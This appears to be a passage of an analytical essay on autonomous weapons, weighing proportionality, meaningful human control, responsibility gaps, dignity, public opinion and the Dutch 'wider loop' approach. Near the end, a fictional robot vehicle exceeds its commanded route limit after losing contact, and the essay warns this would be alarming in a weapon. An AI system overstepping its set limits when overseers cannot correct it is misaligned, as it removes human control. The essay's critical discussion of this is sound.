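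Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder to automate. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Militaries already have methods for estimating the harm from the weapon's blast, the buildings nearby and the people likely to be inside. But the advantage depends on context, since destroying a headquarters matters more at the start of a war than when the enemy is collapsing.

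Schmitt and Thurnher's solution is for a person to decide in advance how many expected civilian deaths are acceptable for each type of target. In intense fighting, for example, a commander might allow at most one for an enemy tank. Software might later raise that limit by itself for a large group of tanks, or for a tank heading toward the front. If destroying a tank wouldn't justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and nobody can adjust the limit, the commander must not send the weapon.

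This keeps a human judgment in the process, but an old one. The two lawyers concede that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it runs after someone last adjusted it. Refugees may have moved into the valley since then. Heller replies that soldiers have the same problem, because a cruise missile can be in the air for 15 minutes after launch.

The duty to take precautions may be the most important restriction. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose the weapon likely to do civilians the least harm without giving up military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm, unless the human-controlled one is less likely to succeed or puts its operator at significant risk. They add that a ban could harm civilians by forcing a commander to use a cruder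 weapon. The rule is stricter than critics often allow, but its exceptions are wide because they cover the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons, which are to improve their chances of success and protect their people.

They conclude that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'", since people program the weapon, launch it and answer for it. That is true only of the larger loop, in which deciding to use a weapon counts as control. Nobody is in the loop for the individual attack, and they argue that the law allows this.

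### Cool heads beforehand

Heller would go further and drop the demand for human control during combat. He cites a simulation in which trained officers from a ship's air-defense unit judged how threatening incoming aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. The officers ignored base rates and the reliability of their sources, and gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

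He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon can handle the mission at least as well as soldiers would. They make these decisions while rested and not under fire, and they can debate them.

They also know less, because the battle hasn't happened yet. Certification lets people decide calmly, but without current information. That is acceptable for a minefield aimed at known enemy submarines, but not for a street where the people change every hour.

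### Better than whom?

Certification requires evidence that the machine performs as well as soldiers. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) call the belief that machines will behave better in war "an article of faith" and argue that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Heller cited a system that sorted images of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and another that recognized certain guns with nearly 95% certainty. The first figure came from the company's own material, and the second from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither is strong evidence of how a system would perform on a smoke-filled street where the enemy is trying to fool the camera.

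In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes some criticism of companies' claims but not of the principle. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must prove this. He notes that armies can't test soldiers in every situation either, and that no exercise reproduces the fear of death.

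This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection. But armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and different soldiers fail in different ways, whereas a fault in a program is in every copy. Still, doubts based on what AI couldn't do in 2023 are less convincing now. Heller thought then that machines with common sense were probably decades away, which now looks too pessimistic. The open question is more about reliability on a battlefield than about intelligence.

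Even good evidence comparing the machine with an unaided soldier would not settle whether it should attack without human approval, because the obvious alternative is a person using the same machine. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects direct comparisons between machine and human reliability, because results depend on who uses the weapon and in what setting.

Suppose that in 100 encounters with civilians, a soldier alone would wrongly attack 10 times and a machine alone 5 times (these numbers are invented). If the machine proposes attacks and a person must approve each one, there can be at most 5 wrong attacks, because the person can only reject the machine's proposals. If the two err independently, the expected number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5. If the person approves everything, it stays at 5.

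So the case for dropping human approval has to rest on the problems that approval causes, even if a machine clearly outperforms soldiers. Lawful targets may escape during the wait, and a weapon that needs approval is useless once its link to the operator is cut. Delay can also endanger civilians, since a rocket that nobody intercepts in time may land on a town.

The Vincennes is a weak counterexample, because although its crew had a computer to help, they could start an attack that didn't fit the computer's data, which a person who can only veto could not do. The data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Heller also replies that supervisors trust machines too much or too little, or stop paying attention. If he is right, human approval may add very little.

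### Missiles, tanks and people

Support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the target. Defenses against incoming missiles and rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, have the widest support, and many critics accept them. A 2012 American policy let supervised weapons defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but did not let them select humans as targets. Other uses were allowed only with approval from senior officials.

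Tanks in a desert and submarines at sea may have no civilians nearby, but they have crews, and crews can surrender. Aircrews signal surrender by waggling their aircraft's wings, and sailors by lowering their flag. A weapon that can't recognize these signals could kill people the law protects.

Weapons that select human targets in cities have the weakest support, even among defenders of autonomy. Schmitt and Thurnher would consider such a weapon unlawful in itself if it couldn't distinguish civilians from combatants. Heller thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that doing so in dense urban fighting could take decades or never happen. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines can't reduce suffering by obeying the law better than people do.

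*Programmed to Obey*, a law article from November 2025, takes no position on whether they can. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thinks the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy, even if machines targeted better than humans and saved many lives.

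## The case for a human decision on every attack

Most people who want a human decision on every attack share Heyns's moral objection to machines that kill on their own. They also doubt that machines can follow the law and expect that nobody would be held responsible for the machines' crimes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress in June to keep the most consequential judgment in war "as a human act".

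The main organizations behind the demand for a human decision on every attack want something slightly different. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to diplomats, called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) called for a treaty that would ban only autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that require meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 groups that Human Rights Watch co-founded, is working for the same treaty.

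Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would allow the rest if there are limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and if a person supervises them and can step in.

Both organizations want a person to control each attack, though it is hard to define what counts as a single attack. Neither demands that a person approve every shot, and both positions leave room for a system like Iron Dome.

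### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" was introduced in 2013 by Article 36, a small British organization named after the article of a 1977 treaty that obliges states to check whether their new weapons are lawful. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes the idea as a major theme of the UN talks in May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cites the difficulty of establishing such control as a reason for a ban, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

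Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. So there has to be some control, and it has to amount to something. The organization proposes four conditions:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users know how it will respond and it fails without causing a disaster.
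- The user has accurate information about the result they want, the weapon (including what kinds of object it will treat as targets) and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a judgment and acts on it while the information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable for the result, including those who built the weapon and supplied the information.

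Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 fairly replies that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until somebody defined them, and the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem. The conditions don't remove the vagueness either, because none of them includes a threshold for, say, how much an officer has to know about a village before sending a weapon there.

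The requirements for meaningful human control are looser than the term suggests. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that it could come from "another system, process, or human". Only another machine could intervene within a picosecond, so even Roff and Moyes, who developed the concept, would leave some emergency stops to machines, as long as identifiable people remain accountable.

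The conditions are most useful for comparing weapons. Article 36 notes that a weapon that searches a larger area or for longer is less predictable than another in equally complex surroundings, so its user has less control. While it searches, people may enter the area or the commander's aims may change. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a few streets. By this measure, even an air-to-air missile that locks on after launch is under much more human control than a Harpy.

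Article 36 also argues that the law of war is addressed to people, however good machines get. A machine programmed to attack the heat pattern of an armored vehicle is running a process whose results a commander has tried to anticipate, not applying the law. The 1977 treaty places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the target, weigh the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. On this reading, a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher, as well as Heller, think a person can make the necessary judgments before launch.

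The two readings may be closer than they look, because Article 36 accepts that one "attack" can include several strikes on several objects. The organization worries that the word will be stretched to cover much more as weapons become autonomous. A military could call a week of hunting for targets across a whole valley a single attack, have an officer approve it once, and formally comply with the rule.

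*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. It was probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody chose the field and the moment, so someone defending the strike could call it one attack with a human decision behind it. Whether the control was meaningful depends on how sure the person who chose the field was about who was in it and how long it would be before anyone else entered.

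### When approval becomes a formality

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, ranked the ways in which a person and a program can share an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, use a slightly modified version of his five levels:

| Level | What the person and the program do | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
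| 2 | The program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | The program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort | On the loop |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks according to the mission set at the start | Out of the loop |

Approval can easily become a formality at level 3. At level 2, a person has to compare targets and so has to think about what makes one a better choice than another. At level 3, the program proposes a single target for the person to approve or reject, and the evidence often comes from that same program. The person can approve the target without a reason but has to find something wrong to reject it. Sharkey worried about automation bias at this level, and experiments on human supervision have tried to measure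 that bias.

But the level alone doesn't determine how much judgment a person exercises. An officer at level 3 who has an hour, separate surveillance video and the freedom to refuse may think harder than one at level 2 who must pick from forty suggestions in a minute. The suggestions on a level 2 list could also all be wrong.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty rule based on these levels. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and any level with less human control would need an exception agreed by states. Level 3 would be enough for a planned strike, since people have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. It would also be the minimum for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as the sentry robot on South Korea's border with the North, so that someone can check whether they are wounded or surrendering. Level 4 would be enough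 for purely defensive systems that shoot down rockets and shells. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or work in a swarm would count strongly in favor of levels 1 and 2, because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

This demand seems to me more workable than one rule for all weapons, because Iron Dome and a drone over a town raise different problems. But it is strictest about swarms and loitering munitions, the weapons that militaries most want to use without an operator for each one.

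### Who would answer for a robot's war crime?

Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There was no malfunction. The AI detected the surrender and attacked deliberately, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI chose to attack.

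His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies at least this, and that without it we treat them "like vermin". Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't deter war crimes if they can't identify who is responsible for them. He then considers three candidates for who could be held responsible.

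1. **The programmer.** Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on that risk. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
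2. **The commander.** An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for it. A shell doesn't choose its target, though. The more a machine's own choices determine whom it attacks, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.
3. **The machine.** Punishment requires something that can suffer, and suffer in a way that would leave us owing it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines ever will. If they did, sending them to war would no longer spare anyone, because their deaths would matter as much as soldiers' deaths.

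Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander doesn't fully control what happens, but the child doesn't understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment. Autonomous weapons would leave the same gap in responsibility. A military could still hold the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing officers for things they couldn't control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

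Militaries generally prefer to say that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose to use. This works well for existing weapons, which Sparrow himself treats as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a Harpy dives into the wrong radar, its crew can be held responsible because they chose the area and knew what the weapon was designed to attack. The US government holds that humans retain responsibility, as the title of the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) indicates. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes AI as the latest in a line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombers, that moved soldiers away from the harm they caused without changing the moral structure that governs it.

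The reply also covers more of Sparrow's future machines than he allows. An officer who sends out a weapon with no idea what it will do is reckless, and we can blame people for recklessness. The gap remains only when a machine with a good record, used carefully, does something terrible that nobody had reason to expect. International criminal law struggles with that case. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a conviction requires a guilty state of mind, which a careful officer wouldn't have. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but Human Rights Watch argues that they could neither prevent nor punish a robot's crimes. When a human soldier commits an atrocity without warning, a court can at least try the soldier.

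Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths typical. If such deaths turned out to be very rare, I think his argument would lose much of its force.

Requiring human approval doesn't automatically settle who is to blame for a wrongful attack. Sparrow thinks it would, until military pressure led to its removal. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks each aircraft on the display as friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot fires on it, is the pilot to blame?

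Lawmakers can make sure that somebody is responsible for each attack. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, introduced on July 17, 2026, that would have the Pentagon identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The article comments that responsibility can't come down to "who clicks last".

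The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what can go wrong a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had relied on it.

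An operator at level 3, with a few seconds to decide and no independent evidence, would be in much the same position. Requiring someone to approve each attack could then make matters worse, because that person could be punished for attacks they did not control. The operator may suffer even if no court gets involved. *Conscientious Centaurs* considers how working closely with machines could expose soldiers to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

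Human Rights Watch offers a better way to assign responsibility than naming an operator. If the law required meaningful human control, a commander could be liable for using any weapon without it, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. The commander would then be blamed for the choice of weapon, which is within their control.

### Dignity

The dignity argument would apply even if someone were always held accountable for the deaths. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes, because it is not alive, and that it reduces people to data points such as weight, heat or sound, which the group calls "digital dehumanization". Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a machine's victim has nobody to appeal to, whereas a person facing a soldier can hope that the soldier will recognize a fellow human being.

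*Crimes of Dispassion* adds that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. However, people ran those systems and approved the killings. That history is a good reason to fear efficient killing organizations, but it doesn't suggest that adding a human approver makes them humane.

An obvious objection is that ordinary weapons fail the same test. Nobody can plead with an artillery shell, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. In one version of the argument that Heller describes, a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice. Drone crews risk very little, so that version would condemn remotely controlled weapons too. A defender could say that a gunner or a drone pilot can at least refuse. That is true, and probably the best point in the argument's favor, but it is a much weaker claim than saying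 that the attacker recognizes the victim's humanity.

The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* reports that in 2024 a co-founder of Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, asked opponents where the moral high ground was in a landmine, which can't distinguish between its victims. The example is awkward for him because most countries have renounced antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch points out that the 1997 treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. Human control is the difference between the two, but states banned the first kind largely because they maimed civilians, often long after the fighting had ended. The treaty is therefore better evidence for concern about indiscriminate weapons than for concern about dignity.

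The hardest question for the dignity argument is how many extra deaths it can justify. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and autonomous weapons would kill five, someone who rejects the weapons on grounds of dignity accepts five more deaths. Heyns openly accepts this kind of loss, and the law of war does forbid some acts whatever they would achieve, such as killing prisoners to end a war sooner. But the five civilians the weapons would have spared would presumably rather live, and when civilians die by accident, no human has deliberated about their lives, whether soldiers or autonomous weapons killed them.

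The argument is therefore more convincing for the people an attack is meant to kill, who are mostly combatants, than for civilians hit by mistake. It helps explain why both Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross want a special ban on weapons that target people. It doesn't apply to machines that shoot down rockets.

### A wrong decision in the mountains

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues for judgment on the spot by recounting a decision he got wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, his platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers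 were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

Ramos writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that letting the machine decide would be a mistake. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. A city street is different, because a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context and behavior.

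This is a strange case to choose as evidence that people judge well. Ramos had time, authority and the best-trained observers available, yet every human report supported the same wrong conclusion. Of Article 36's conditions, he lacked only accurate information, which a machine might have supplied. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close combat also needs more support, since AI has passed so many supposed limits in the last few years. His story is much better evidence about responsibility, because it was clear who had made the decision and he owned up to it within moments.

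Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to spread to policing, where judgment on the spot matters even more. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so much of an officer's job is to make shooting unnecessary. An officer can talk to a frightened man with a knife. A machine may misread him because he doesn't know how to behave in front of it. Some of this may change as AI gets better at conversation, but the military reasons for letting weapons act without approval, such as massed missile attacks and jammed communication links, hardly apply to the police.

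### What people in nine countries think

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to public feeling, which has some standing in law. Under the Martens Clause, which Human Rights Watch cites, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and within each group the machine's independence increased. Other questions covered attitudes to AI, war and autonomous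 weapons. These are some of the average answers from four of the countries:

| | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyzes satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| An AI-controlled defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |
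| Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.71 |

The system that kills without human intervention had the lowest support of the six uses in every country. But its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, so most publics were far from finding it intolerable.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, and either side of the debate could quote the one that suits it. Americans agreed strongly, at 6.05, that machines should *never* make life-and-death decisions without human control, but gave 4.31 to a machine that makes such decisions. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the principle mentions life and death, while the example describes a "defense system" and "enemy units" and doesn't mention civilians.

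Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for military AI across all six uses. It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits to society was about four times as strongly associated with support for that system. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more favorable to military AI, perhaps because they thought that if the technology was dangerous, their own country needed to have it. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether any of these attitudes caused another.

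The survey suggests that a government would meet more resistance to removing people from lethal decisions than to using AI for planning or intelligence. It can't show whether the weapons are reliable or whether using them is right. Many respondents had no settled view, and about a third of the French sample didn't rate the fully autonomous system. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of this kind of war. None of its six questions described an autonomous weapon sent out to attack, for which the researchers would expect moral opposition to matter more.

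## The case for control by command, design and limits set in advance

Even when a defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention, people have chosen where to put it, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on. Supporters of a middle position think people can keep real control without approving each attack if they choose the mission, the types of target, the area, the duration and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when to use force), and have tested the weapon well enough to know how it will behave. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, expected people to stay in command "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task".

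### At what level?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who hopes machines will obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, thinks the real question about a human in the loop is at what level. A person might confirm every shot, or might order a machine to take a position with whatever force it needs. Several kinds of order lie between these two:

| What the person decides | What the machine decides |
|---|---|
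| Each shot at each target | How to aim and steer |
| Which specific targets to attack | When to fire and how to reach them |
| A type of target, in a small area, for minutes | Which objects fit the description |
| A type of target, in a large area, for hours | Which objects fit, and so where, when and in what surroundings to attack |
| A goal, such as taking a position by any means | What counts as a target, and everything else |

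Supporters of advance control readily accept an order to attack one type of target in a small area for a few minutes. They have little basis for defending an order to take a position by any means, because it sets almost no limits in advance. Long searches over large areas are the difficult cases.

*Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), an article on the Australian policy site The Strategist, measures human control by how many of the three tasks in an attack are left to people. The tasks are defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. A Patriot missile battery that waits for an operator to press "Confirm" does one of these on its own, while Phalanx and a naval mine each do two. But this measure treats Phalanx and the mine as equal, although a crew can switch Phalanx off after an attack and a mine may stay active for years. How long a weapon operates and over what area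 matter at least as much as the number of tasks it does on its own.

### The Dutch wider loop

The best-known version of the middle position comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law. They argued that a weapon could choose its own targets and still be under meaningful human control. According to the Dutch government, they meant a weapon that attacks whatever matches its programmed criteria and that nobody can stop once people have decided to use it. People would still be in "the wider loop", the whole process of planning an attack.

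The Dutch government explained that before launch, people choose the targets and the weapon, plan the attack and estimate the harm to civilians, and that afterwards they assess the effects. The advisers added conditions taken from Horowitz and Scharre. Like Article 36's conditions, these call for informed decisions and a well-tested weapon, but they don't require that anyone be able to intervene.

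The best argument for control set in advance is historical. People have fought without a live view of the target area since the catapult, and only modern weapons let anyone redirect a projectile or call it off in flight. ICRC (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, also questions whether the operators of today's crewed weapons have the direct control that people assume. But a catapult stone or an artillery shell lands soon after launch, roughly where somebody aimed it, so the comparison becomes weaker the longer a weapon searches for a target.

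The Dutch advisers recognized this and accepted Article 36's point that control decreases as a search gets longer or wider, as the target description gets looser, or as more objects fit it. For example, a weapon that recognizes vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the Dutch foreign and defense ministers, called the type of target, the duration, the area and the circumstances a good basis for regulation. They wrote that an incoming missile over the open sea calls for different restrictions from a chaotic fight in a crowded area, and for this reason they declined to endorse any one definition of meaningful human control.

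### One order, two searches

Suppose a commander orders a loitering munition like Harpy to attack any military radar of a certain type that it finds in a given area before its time runs out.

In the first case, the area is 10 square kilometers of sea and the time is 20 minutes. A patrol aircraft has just found an enemy warship operating its radar there, and the sea is otherwise empty. A ship at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the commander also has to know what is sailing within 12 kilometers of the edge. If the area is a circle, the total is about 630 square kilometers, which an aircraft can search beforehand. The munition will almost certainly hit either the warship or nothing.

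In the second case, the search covers 1,000 square kilometers of hills, farmland and towns and lasts six hours. The commander has reports of enemy mobile radars in the area. A truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could start 360 kilometers away and arrive before the search ends. To know everything that might enter, the commander would have to watch about 450,000 square kilometers, an area the size of Sweden.

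| What the commander knows at launch | Sea, 20 minutes | Mixed terrain, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Which radar the munition will hit | The warship's, if any | One of an unknown number |
| What will be next to it | Open water | Perhaps a field, perhaps a hospital |
| How old the information will be when it strikes | Little more than 20 minutes | Six hours or more |
| Whether the attack will still be worthwhile | Almost certainly | Unclear, since the front may have moved |

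Suppose that radars that match the description but that the commander would not want to hit turn up at random at a rate *r* per square kilometer per hour. The expected number during a search of area *A* and duration *T* is *rAT*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). If *r* is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance is about 0.03% for the search over the sea and 45% for the longer search over land. The calculation favors the land search, because it applies the same rate to a region with towns as to an empty sea.

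The wording of the order is the same in both cases, but in the first the commander has in effect chosen the target and left the machine to find it. In the second, the commander has chosen a category and can only hope that no unsuitable radar turns up.

The commander could divide the longer search into pieces as small as the first. Covering 100 areas in each of 18 periods of 20 minutes would take 1,800 separate decisions, each with fresh reconnaissance. Most militaries would be tempted to give one order instead.

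### What "appropriate" leaves open

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not define "appropriate". An article in Providence, an American foreign policy magazine, found only one promise in Pentagon policy to keep a human in the loop, which the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made for nuclear weapons. A panel of senior officials decides whether each new autonomous weapon design meets the standard.

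The Dutch ministers' reason for avoiding a single definition also supports this flexibility. But the standard doesn't specify whose judgment counts, what that person must know or how long the judgment stays valid. An officer could judge either of the radar searches worthwhile, so the phrase alone doesn't rule out the second, though the law of war might.

Judgment is also different from control. AIV and CAVV pointed out in 2015 that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is judging whether to give up direct control over the choice of targets. Even if that judgment is sound, the commander no longer has direct control over that choice once the weapon is sent out.

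In 2024 the United States told the UN that the key issue was "ensuring that machines help effectuate the intention of commanders". DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure this without control. He thinks the United States sometimes rejects the word "control" because it takes it to mean manual control. He is probably right that American practice is closer to meaningful human control than American diplomacy suggests. But a commander's intention can be as vague as an order. If the intention is to destroy the enemy's radars, a munition that hits a radar beside a hospital has carried it out.

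### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. Their model is mission command, a practice dating back to the Prussian army in which the commander explains an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Like Adams, they object to depending on a radio link that an enemy can attack. They add that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines.

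Hepworth and colleagues took the term "advance control directives" from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt. Devitt modeled the directives on the documents in which patients set out what care they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A person would specify in advance what the system may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues would leave much more to the system's interpretation.

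One example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves.

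Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should. That is probably true for an ambulance, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon, because the vehicle exceeded its limit just when nobody could correct it. If the limit were the edge of a search area, a munition with the same software might follow a radar into a town because it had lost contact and calculated that the commander would approve. The researchers say their proposal applies to all military AI, including autonomous weapons.

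Mission command also depends on trust between people who share training and a culture, and who can question each other afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't share in mutual trust, but think a commander's confidence in the machine may be enough. Robert J. Bunker, from whom Adams borrowed the phrase "human space", judged in 2020 that machines could only partly meet most principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues raise several of those ratings to "yes", partly on the basis of a story they wrote in which the machine does well. Progress in AI makes it quite believable that a machine could understand a spoken order, but the story doesn't show whether it would respect the limits of that order under pressure.

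### Adams's forecast under a better name?

The obvious objection is that control by command, design and limits set in advance is just a new name for what Adams predicted in 2001, that people would be left to give general direction. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) even credits Adams with using the phrase "meaningful human control" before the campaigners did.

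Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach "overly permissive". It can work for a planned strike, because people already know that the target exists and where it is. It helps much less with targets of opportunity, which the weapon itself discovers. The state still owes civilians a duty of care after launch, but its people can no longer affect what happens. The problem is worst with loitering weapons, which may search for a long time. They also quote a 2019 Red Cross statement that control in the wider loop does not "adequately capture" what the law requires.

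In the Dutch House of Representatives, the GroenLinks party argued that the government should insist on a human at least on the loop. The government replied that autonomous weapons could be under meaningful human control, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous" ones, which were not. This conceded very little, because the advisers had described a fully autonomous weapon as one that would even set its own military objective, and doubted that any state would want one.

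The advisers later moved toward their critics. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) calls for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defines as those that select and engage specific targets without human involvement. It concludes that using a weapon that relies on machine learning to choose and attack targets would be unlawful if no human could intervene. In 2015 the advisers had been willing to accept a weapon that nobody could stop. They called for a ban in 2021 because development and investment had grown rapidly since then. Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the recommendation but wanted a definition that excluded Patriot and Goalkeeper, a ship's gun similar to Phalanx.

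The objection holds for the six-hour search, in which the commander gives general direction and the machine makes the choices that matter, but not for the 20-minute search, in which the commander knows which ship the munition will hit. Still, the idea of a wider loop doesn't require a military to keep its searches short, and an extra ten minutes or a few more square kilometers will nearly always look reasonable. The advisers conceded in 2015 that technology might eventually remove some or most meaningful human control, for example if weapons learned to change their own rules.

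### The loop as reassurance

Officials who talk of a wider loop can also keep saying that a human is in the loop, however little that person can affect. This is part of DiNapoli's complaint that the loop terms reassure people without setting a minimum role for the human. He cites three law professors who found nine roles for humans in automated decisions, all of which count as having a human in the loop. Some of these humans correct errors or stop the system in an emergency, while others are there to take the blame or to preserve a job.

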